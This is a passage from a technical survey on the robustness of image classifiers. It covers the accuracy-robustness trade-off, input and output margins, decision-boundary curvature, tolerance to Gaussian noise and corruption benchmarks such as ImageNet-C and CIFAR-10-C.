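Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on the digits, but lowered it with the full training sets, and more so for larger ε. They attribute the drop to networks relying on features that predict the label but that an adversary can easily manipulate.

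One objection is that people seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile features. They add that even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, current networks may still use fragile features, and lose accuracy when robust training stops them from doing so.

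### The reply from class separation

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the classes in common image data sets are close enough for accuracy and robustness to conflict. For every image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any coordinate.

| Data | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
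|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the ε that robustness experiments normally use, which is enough for a robust classifier to exist. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class, measuring the distance to that class's closest possible member. After a perturbation shorter than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands all such perturbations. Its scores are the distances to the classes divided by r, which change by at most 1/r per unit of distance the input moves.

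This classifier requires knowing every image that each class could contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite sample do not prove that the underlying classes are separated. In high dimensions, sampled points are far apart even when their classes overlap. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, although the adversary needs a perturbation of only 0.06. A large sample of these data would therefore pass the separation test easily, yet no classifier for the distribution is both accurate and robust.

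Separation on the benchmarks rules out one possible reason for a conflict between accuracy and robustness, namely that images of different classes nearly coincide. It does not show that a network could learn a robust rule from the available data, a question Yang and colleagues studied experimentally. Of the methods they tried, adversarial training and two related methods produced the smoothest and most robust networks, but these networks did much worse on test images than on training images. Adding dropout to the two related methods narrowed this gap and improved test accuracy both with and without attacks. Better training can therefore recover at least part of the lost accuracy.

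The two positions are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some distributions force a trade-off, while Yang and colleagues found no sign that the standard benchmarks force one at the usual perturbation sizes.

### Margins larger than necessary

Some of the loss of accuracy may also come from pushing the boundary too far. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training enlarges the margin needlessly in certain adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy. They add examples with deliberately wrong labels to the training set. Training on such an example tends to place the boundary in front of it, which limits the margin in that direction. They report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial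 Training* (2022) starts from the same diagnosis and also aims for moderate margins.

A target distance causes the same problem if it is set too high. In the earlier example, nine negative points lie at −1, one positive point lies at +1, and the classifier has a threshold t. The hinge loss for each point is max(0, γ − d), where γ is the target and d is the point's distance from the threshold, counted as negative if the point is misclassified. At γ = 1, the threshold t = 0 brings the loss to zero. At γ = 1.5, no threshold does, and the total loss is lowest at t = 0.5, where the negative points are at the full target distance but the positive point is only 0.5 away. With any target above 2, the best threshold lies beyond the positive point and misclassifies it. The distances here are exact, so the misfit is entirely due to a target larger than the data allow.

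Removing the cap makes this worse. According to Guo and Zhang, rewarding the average distance leads to poor clean accuracy because a few extremely robust examples dominate the sum. They recommend a function that gives more weight to small margins. Rewarding only the smallest margin, however, can slow training, since each batch then improves a single point. Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training raises the minimum margin to achieve accuracy but lowers the average margin, which reduces robustness. They obtained better robustness with a term that promotes the average margin. The results differ partly because accuracy depends on the points nearest the boundary, while a common measure of robustness is the average length of a successful perturbation.

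### What little is known about random noise

Almost all of this evidence concerns worst-case perturbations. Brooks and colleagues tested only attacks, and Fazlyab and colleagues tested only attacks and certificates. Elsayed and colleagues found in one experiment that margin training also helped against Gaussian input noise, but they ran it only on the digits, the easiest of their data sets, and not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

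A certificate against worst-case perturbations covers very little random noise. The guaranteed distance of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 is about the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0025, a standard deviation smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel. A network may tolerate much more noise than that, but only a test with noise can show this.

The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not carry over to random noise. Suppose Gaussian noise with σ = 1 affects every feature, with D = 10,000 and η = 0.03 as before. Most of the noise cancels in the average of the weak features, so the classifier that uses this average is still right 98.3% of the time, while the accuracy of the classifier that uses only the first feature drops from 95% to 80.7%. The "non-robust" classifier is therefore more accurate both on clean inputs and under noise.

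The choice of norm explains the reversal. The typical input margin, measured by the largest change to any feature, is 0.03 for the averaging classifier and 1 for the other. In Euclidean distance, it is 3 for the averaging classifier and still 1 for the other. The adversary's change of 0.06 in each of 10,000 features has a Euclidean length of 6. The Euclidean margin determines a linear classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise, so training for a large margin by the first measure, as in the experiments with DyART, could reduce tolerance to Gaussian noise on data of this kind.

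Training for tolerance to random noise can also cost clean accuracy. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites several studies that found such a trade-off when networks trained on randomly altered images, and it also appeared in the CIFAR-10 experiments with noise described earlier. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) uses simple examples to separate the two quantities involved. Let A be the clean accuracy and R the probability that a perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. With two classes, and if R is the same for right and wrong predictions, the accuracy on perturbed inputs is

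AR + (1 − A)(1 − R).

If R is 0.4, raising the clean accuracy from 90% to 100% lowers the accuracy on perturbed inputs from 42% to 40%. When R is above one half, higher clean accuracy always raises the accuracy on perturbed inputs. A worst-case perturbation can easily reduce R below one half, but Gaussian noise cannot if the boundary is flat, because it flips any given prediction less than half the time.

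## Measurements of margin and noise tolerance in trained networks

For a linear classifier, the input margin determines the error rate under Gaussian noise. A network's boundary can be curved, so only measurement can show whether its margin and noise tolerance are related in the same way. In most image classifiers measured so far, the relation is close to that for a flat boundary, but some networks do not follow it. The input margin is also a poor predictor of accuracy on new clean images.

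### Searching for the nearest error

These measurements estimate the input margin with an attack that searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. As in the earlier experiments, the result is an upper bound, because the attack may miss a shorter one.

Noise tolerance is easier to measure than the margin, because it only requires adding random noise to the image many times and counting the errors. With 1,000 draws and a true error rate of 1%, the estimate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. An attack can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it, so a weak attack makes the margin look too large relative to the noise tolerance.

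One can check margins estimated with one attack against the results of other attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins with the FAB attack and found the share of test images that were correctly classified with a margin above 8/255 per coordinate. This share differed from the accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

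Random noise provides another way to test defences against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to hide errors from gradient-based attacks without removing them. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a defence stops attacks but leaves noise tolerance unchanged, the attacks have probably failed to find errors that are still there.

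### The distance to the boundary in a random direction

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived how far an input has to move in a random direction before its class changes. If the boundary is flat and the input margin is d, a random line through the input meets the boundary at distance d/|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the line and the shortest path to the boundary. In D dimensions |cos θ| is typically about 1/√D, and the median distance is about 1.5√D·d. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, √D is nearly 390.

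They also consider an adversary who can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of k dimensions. The projection of any fixed vector onto such a subspace keeps about k/D of its squared length, so the shortest successful perturbation has length about √(D/k)·d, where d is the input margin. If k is 1% of D, the adversary needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the input margin. Mostly random noise can therefore still change the classification if an adversary can choose a small part of it.

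For curved boundaries, the result requires a limit on the curvature. At each boundary point, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it, and do the same for the other side. Let R be the smallest radius that occurs anywhere on the boundary. The condition is

R ≥ 5ζ(D/k)·d,

where ζ is a constant close to 1 when k is at least 250. The distance in the subspace is then, with high probability, between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(D/k)·d, with further factors that are also close to 1 for large k.

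The factor D/k comes from the distance the perturbation travels parallel to the boundary, which is about √(D/k)·d. A sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about u²/(2R) over a sideways distance u. With u = √(D/k)·d and R = 5(D/k)·d, the departure is a tenth of the input margin.

For a single random direction, the condition is far stricter. Some directions run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away, so ζ must exceed 1,000 for the two-class result to hold with 80% probability. On CIFAR-10, R would then have to be about 17 million times the input margin. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, so it allows sharp corners where the boundaries of different pairs meet. It does not apply to distant classes.

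Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on four networks. For 1,000 images per network, they divided the distance found in a random subspace by the product of √(D/k) and the estimated input margin. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this ratio. The last column shows what a single flat boundary would give for the smallest subspaces.

| Network and data | k = D/4 | k = D/16 | k = D/100 | Flat boundary, k = D/100 |
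|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

The means are within 8% of the flat-boundary values. However, the smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions for the digits, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,500 for ImageNet, so the table does not cover a single random direction. The searches used to find both distances can also miss the nearest error, which could make their ratio too high or too low.

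The evidence on curvature itself is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which can miss bends in other directions. Fawzi and colleagues drew slices that each contained the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries looked nearly straight except at corners between classes, and the curvature in one set of slices met the condition for k as small as D/1,000.

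Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied the same photographs at several resolutions. If the decision boundary is flat and a network tolerates equal noise per pixel at every resolution, the worst-case change per pixel shrinks like 1/√D, where D is the input dimension. Attacks did become easier as resolution increased, across a range of architectures. The result covers only worst-case perturbations, and the cause could lie in the geometry of the images or in the networks.

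### Margins compared with noise tolerance, image by image

Ford and colleagues measured margin and noise tolerance on the same images. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from the image. They compared three networks on CIFAR-10, trained normally, adversarially and with Gaussian noise. On ImageNet they compared two, trained normally and with noise. The noise training added fresh noise to each image, with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.4.

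Most images fell close to the line d = 2.33σ. So attacks find errors about as close to the images as one would expect from the networks' error rates under noise, and no unusual boundary shape is needed to explain them. The search stopped at a length of 1, so the measurements cannot distinguish between margins larger than 1.

Individual images can deviate considerably from the flat-boundary prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as a frog. A flat boundary with that error rate would be 0.115 away, while the attack found an error at 0.159. (The paper gives 0.081 for the flat boundary, which corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as a miniature poodle. The predicted distance was 0.246 and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189, but an attack allowed to produce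 any wrong class found an error 0.024 away.

Noise training and adversarial training both raised the average noise tolerance and the average distance to the nearest error, but noise training raised tolerance more and adversarial training raised distance more. The adversarially trained network also departed most from the line expected for a flat boundary, tolerating less random noise than its distance to the nearest error would suggest.

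Having many rival classes could explain part of this departure, because noise can cross any class boundary, while the input margin depends only on the nearest one. If nine flat boundaries lay at the same distance in unrelated directions, a total error rate of 1% would put them at 3.06σ, compared with 2.33σ for a single boundary. A weaker attack on the adversarially trained network would produce the same pattern.

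Ford and colleagues also measured distances from noisy images. The isoperimetric inequality described earlier sets an upper limit on these distances for error regions of any shape. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. The measured distances were close to the limit for all five networks. Since PGD overestimates distances, the true values may be somewhat further below it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing the error rate under noise. The inequality rules out a large increase without such a reduction.

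Networks trained with noise still made errors on noisy test images. With σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network fitted 99.9% of the noisy training images but classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly. On ImageNet, training with noise up to σ = 0.4 lowered accuracy on clean images more for the training set (from 91.5% to 87.7%) than for the test set (from 75.9% to 74.2%). Accuracy on noisy test images was 65.2%.

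### A network with a large margin and poor noise tolerance

The flat-boundary relation did not hold for a network adversarially trained on handwritten digits. This network withstands small changes to every pixel, but Ford and colleagues found that it did worse than an ordinary network under most kinds of random noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was 27.5% under pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. It did better only when the noise shifted pixels to slightly different positions, scoring 93.2% compared with 89.5%.

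Earlier work had suggested that this network thresholds its input, in effect rounding each pixel to black or white. If the threshold is 0.5, a black pixel, with value 0, can change by up to 0.5 without effect. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes 4.8% of black pixels past the threshold, so they count as white. In a mostly black image of 784 pixels, that is more than 30 pixels. The network's response is flat near the clean image and steep farther away, so a large margin per coordinate does not make it robust to Gaussian noise.

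### Other corruptions

Ford and colleagues also tested their networks on a standard benchmark of image corruptions, such as blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five levels. The overall average leaves out Gaussian noise. Shot noise is pixel noise related to Gaussian noise that occurs in dim light.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast |
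|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 74.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 51.8% | 41.5% |

Adversarial training and mild noise training raise average accuracy by almost the same amount, but noise training does best on noise, while adversarial training does better than noise training on every kind of blur. On glass blur, adversarial training raises accuracy from 51.1% to 80.2%.

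Both methods do much worse than ordinary training on fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy is 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with training on mild noise. Both corruptions make large changes to the image in a non-random direction. Reducing contrast, for example, moves every pixel towards grey, over a distance much longer than a typical input margin. Neither the margin nor the Gaussian error rate therefore predicts its effect.

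The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where training on noise raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% on the corruptions that Ford and colleagues could apply, but reduced accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. The noise-trained network was 57% accurate on images with the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the same images after JPEG compression, which makes a difference that people can hardly see.

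### The shape of the boundary near an image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions from each image. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They then drew 100 random directions within the subspace that these perturbations span and found the distance to the boundary along each. Every distance is again an upper bound, and choosing the directions one after another is not guaranteed to give the best set.

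The boundary stayed close as the subspace grew, and the distances to it rose smoothly. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the first direction reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%. A perturbation of the same length along the tenth direction reduced it to 10.5%. With adversarial training, accuracy after a perturbation of length 0.5 was 65.4% along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth.

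Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image, but an exact search on a linear classifier would find at most nine. With ten classes, at most nine planes separate an image's class from the others, and a perturbation orthogonal to the normals of all these planes never changes the class. The boundary must therefore bend or consist of many pieces, unless the search missed the true shortest direction and found several directions that cross the same plane.

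In some subspaces the boundary is far from flat. For one image, the average distance over 100 random directions in the 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093, and it varied by less than 1% when they drew new directions. This implies that the individual distances differed by less than about 10%. With a single flat boundary, the middle half of the distances alone would span a factor of 3.6. The boundary points found for this image therefore lie at nearly the same distance, as they would on part of a sphere. (Only boundary points within the valid range of pixel values count, and for the ordinary network these existed in as few as 40% of the directions.)

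Random noise does not necessarily reach these errors easily. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.031 has a typical length of 0.22 within a 50-dimensional subspace, well beyond 0.093. If only the position within the subspace mattered, such noise would often change the class. Yet the normally trained network of Nguyen and colleagues was 87.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 at this noise level. The noise also moves the image in more than 3,000 other directions, and the errors may be farther from the shifted image. Paiton and colleagues did not measure error rates under noise, so their distances complement measurements on noisy images but cannot replace them.

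### Curvature and the training method

Paiton and colleagues measured how the boundary bends by computing its principal curvatures, which are the largest and smallest rates of bending at a point and the rates in the directions between them. A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction. The calculation requires second derivatives, so they used networks with a smooth activation instead of ReLUs.

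They derived their formula from differential geometry and tested it on spheres, where it was exact to numerical precision and two earlier formulas were not. The formula from a 2019 thesis projects with gradients that have not been scaled to length 1, and its errors are very large. The 2016 formula finds the correct curvatures but adds a spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. This zero accounts for all of its error on the spheres, but with 3,072 input coordinates it would hardly change the average curvature. The correction therefore matters much more for results based on the 2019 formula than for those based on the 2016 formula.

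The decision boundary was more curved near adversarial perturbations than between two test images, and the curvature was greater in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, mainly in the adversarial subspaces.

These results fit the flat-boundary picture better than the distances alone suggest. A boundary can bend sharply in a few directions that an attack finds and still behave as if nearly flat under random noise, because the effect of noise depends on the mean curvature over all directions along the boundary. If this mean is c, Gaussian noise shifts the boundary relative to the noisy image by about ½σ²Dc on average. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.04 and an input margin of 2.33σ, a mean curvature of only 0.04 would produce a shift as large as the margin. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point,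 and these partly cancel in the mean. This cancellation could explain why Ford and colleagues saw nearly linear behaviour despite the bends.

The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or clean accuracy did. The comparison covered ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The two networks with ordinary training had similar distances, and adversarial training increased the distances in both architectures. The curvature measurements on the WideResNet used only ten images, and each CIFAR-10 network was trained only once. The comparison did not include noise training.

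Adversarial training also spread the errors near an image more evenly across classes, for eight of the ten original classes in the ResNet-50 and six in the WideResNet. This is consistent with the explanation that several rival boundaries make noise more harmful than would be expected from the distance to the nearest one alone, but the evidence is indirect.

### Jacobian norms, margins and accuracy on new images

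Margins and Jacobian norms might also predict how well a network classifies new clean images. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested this on thousands of fully connected networks that varied in size, activation function and training settings. For most comparisons, they kept only networks that classified the whole training set correctly, so the gap between training and test accuracy depended only on test errors. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10.

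Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm at the test images had a smaller generalization gap on all four data sets. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Correct labels, data augmentation, ReLUs and training on small batches each improved accuracy on new images and was associated with a smaller Jacobian norm.

The Jacobian here is that of the probabilities after the softmax. The Jacobian of the scores predicted test accuracy less well. For two classes, the norm for the probabilities is

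√2·p(1 − p)‖∇g‖,

where g is the difference between the scores and p is the probability of one class. Along the shortest path across the boundary, p(1 − p)‖∇g‖ is the rate at which p changes with distance. It is large only near the boundary and adds up to 1 over the whole crossing. If the probabilities change steeply there, the average norm is therefore about √2 times the density of test images at the boundary, per unit of distance. A network with many test images near its boundary is likely to misclassify many of them. The correlation may reflect this crowding more than the steepness of the scores.

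The relation was weaker for individual images. Those with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones, because the softmax Jacobian is small when a network is confidently wrong.

Novak and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norm of a digit classifier along an ellipse through three training images. The norm fell sharply near each image and was larger between them. Derivatives at training points may therefore understate how quickly the output changes farther away, so a linearised margin may be too large.

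Input margins gave less consistent results. Mouton compared margin measures on a public benchmark for using a network's weights and training set to predict its accuracy on new data. In many cases, large margins had no strong relation to test error. The networks were convolutional or fully connected and designed for small images, so the finding does not cover large modern architectures.

Label errors are one reason why margins can fail to track test accuracy. If a mislabelled image is a distance r from an image of its true class and the network fits both labels, the decision boundary must pass between them, so their two input margins add up to at most r. Mouton measured very small margins at mislabelled training images. Noisy training images also had smaller margins than clean ones, and the clean images in the same training sets had smaller margins than they did in networks trained only on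 clean data. An average margin can therefore reflect a few types of training example more than the network's accuracy on new images.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, measured the distance to the decision boundary only along the directions in which the training images vary most. These constrained margins generally predicted test accuracy better than other margin measures. The ordinary input margin often lies along a direction in which real images hardly vary, so it may be a poor guide to accuracy on new images. A constrained margin does not measure tolerance to Gaussian noise, because that noise acts in every direction.

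### Ranking images by output margin

The output margin takes almost no compute, so it would be useful if it indicated which images lie near the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its output margins and input margins rank inputs in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.75 means the two margins agree on 87.5% of pairs.

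τ was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of 32 adversarially trained networks (19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100), each evaluated on 10,000 test images. In further tests, τ was between 0.66 and 0.80 for CIFAR-10 networks trained against Euclidean perturbations and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks.

For a two-class linear classifier, τ is exactly 1 because the output margin is always ‖w‖ times the input margin. A high τ in a network suggests that the average slope between an image and its nearest boundary point is similar for most images. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the scores roughly preserve distances in the directions toward the boundary.

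The two exceptions were a network from Max-Margin Adversarial training, with τ = 0.28, and one from DyART, with τ = 0.43. Both methods enlarge the input margin directly. The networks are robust, with accuracies of 41% and 64% under attack, but their output margins poorly predict which images are vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues found that a threshold on the output margin that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged more than 80% of the others, compared with 13% for the most consistent CIFAR-10 network.

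In these two networks, the features computed before the scores still contained information about the input margin. A small extra network trained to predict the margin from those features, using 5,000 images with estimated margins, raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62. For consistent networks, attacking 500 images was enough to choose a threshold that gave a good estimate of accuracy under attack on the whole test set.

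### From correlation to the effect of a larger margin

Margin consistency compares images within one network. Doubling every input margin would leave τ unchanged, and Ngnawé and colleagues found no relation between τ and a network's accuracy under attack. A high τ therefore helps to find vulnerable images but does not show that raising output margins would move the decision boundary. The ranking also uses only the distance to the nearest error, so it does not measure how often noise causes errors.

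Comparisons between networks have a different problem, because a change in training usually affects several properties at once. Data augmentation, for example, could improve test accuracy by showing the network more varied images and reduce its Jacobian as a side effect. The controlled experiments described earlier separate these effects better. On CIFAR-10, the penalty of Hoffman and colleagues greatly reduced the score Jacobian without improving clean accuracy. A small Jacobian may therefore accompany good accuracy on new images without causing it.

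The case is stronger for noise tolerance, because the error rate under Gaussian noise must fall if the boundary moves away from an image while staying nearly flat. The measurements on photographs support this for networks trained with ordinary, noise-based and adversarial methods. A new method that enlarges margins might not have the same effect, since training can also change the boundary's shape, as it did in the digit network that rounds its pixels.

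## Tests on corrupted images

When the decision boundary is nearly flat, a larger input margin protects against Gaussian noise, which spreads evenly over all directions. Fog, blur and contrast changes instead move an image far in a few directions. Training that enlarges margins improves accuracy on many such corruptions, but usually reduces it on fog and reduced contrast.

### The benchmarks and their scores

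The standard tests come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, and impulse noise, which sets random pixel values to extremes.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
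- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C applies common corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Networks are not supposed to train on the test corruptions, which include Gaussian noise, so the noise results of networks trained on Gaussian noise need to be considered separately.

On ImageNet-C, the score for a corruption is the network's error rate, summed over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so its error rates average about three quarters of AlexNet's. Much of that advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images. A relative version of the score therefore subtracts each network's clean error from its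 error rates before dividing, and by this measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. The relative version also has a flaw, since a classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score of zero.

### Why the direction of a change matters more than its length

Most corruptions move an image much farther than any measured input margin. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) measured the average Euclidean distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The distance was 2.8 for the mildest contrast change, 9.5 for the most severe contrast change and 13.0 for the most severe brightness change. Paiton and colleagues found that attacks of length 0.25 made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify almost every image.

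A short calculation gives a similar distance. Halving the contrast halves each pixel's difference from the image's mean. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, an image with 3,072 coordinates moves by 0.5 × 0.25 × √3,072, or 6.9. A change of this size crosses a flat decision boundary 0.25 away if its direction is within 87.9 degrees of the shortest route to the boundary. The image itself determines the direction of a contrast change, so the 2.3% probability that a random direction would be that close does not apply.

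Two linear classifiers with the same input margin can respond differently to a change in contrast. Let the score be w·x − t, where the weights w have norm 1 and sum to zero. Halving the contrast then halves w·x.

| Classifier | w·x | t | Input margin | Score after halving the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

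Classifiers A and B have the same error rate under Gaussian noise, but only B changes its decision when the contrast falls. C also changes its decision, although its margin is twice that of A. In general, when t is above zero, a positive decision stays positive after this loss of contrast only if the margin is at least t.

Brightening the image by adding 0.1 to every pixel moves it a distance of 5.5, but parallel to all three boundaries, so no score changes. If all the weights were equal, darkening the image by subtracting 0.1 from every pixel would move it 5.5 straight towards the boundary.

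Distance was also a poor guide to accuracy in measurements by Kireev and colleagues. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 93.3% accurate under brightness changes that moved images an average distance of 7.1, but only 47.1% accurate under Gaussian noise that moved them an average of 4.0. For elastic distortion, the distance fell from 7.4 to 4.8 as the severity rose.

### Sorting corruptions by frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for a property that separates the corruptions on which noise training helps from those on which it hurts. They used spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a pattern varies across an image. Fine grain has a high frequency, and a gradual change from light to dark has a low one. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, and so do the changes made by fog and reduced contrast. Gaussian noise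 is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph.

The CIFAR-10 networks compared include one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 and one trained on worst-case perturbations. The AutoAugment network, in the last column, was trained on a learned mixture of image transformations, with brightness and contrast changes removed.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
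|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE, ordinary network = 100 | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

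The two summary rows show that adversarial training raises average accuracy but worsens the mCE, so whether it "helps on common corruptions" can depend on the score. The mCE here divides each error by that of the ordinary network, so an increase in error on an easy corruption counts heavily. On fog, the error rises from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. On shot noise, it falls from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.5.

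Further tests support the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to keep only some frequencies, then rescaled it to a fixed length. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two on noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, but did far worse on high-frequency noise. A network trained with a filter in front of it to remove high frequencies showed a similar pattern, even though its training used no noise or attacks. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and fell from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast.

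Training on Gaussian noise had the same effect on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on images with the fog corruption and from 44.5% to 35.8% on images with the contrast corruption.

Frequency only partly explains robustness to corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise but worse on fog itself, with accuracy falling from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest severity. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because those carry most of the information in a photograph. Two disturbances with the same strength at each frequency can also point in different directions relative to the boundary, and real fog has fixed patterns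 that random noise lacks.

### The margin at each frequency

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the input margin in separate frequency bands. They used DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation within each narrow band that changes the prediction. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this perturbation was much longer at high frequencies than at low ones. Adversarial training lengthened it most at high frequencies, where it was already far longer than the perturbations used in training.

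The training data largely determine this pattern. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the short margins moved to the high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where margins were more even across frequencies, removing the high frequencies from the training images made the margins at those frequencies much larger. A network's decision boundary therefore tends to be close to an image in the directions that help distinguish the classes, and far away in the others.

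These results can be reconciled with those of Yin and colleagues, whose ordinary ImageNet network was robust only at the lowest frequencies. Their test added fixed wave patterns of a set size, whereas DeepFool fits its perturbation to each image. A network can tolerate a typical low-frequency wave and still misclassify an image after a small low-frequency change fitted to it.

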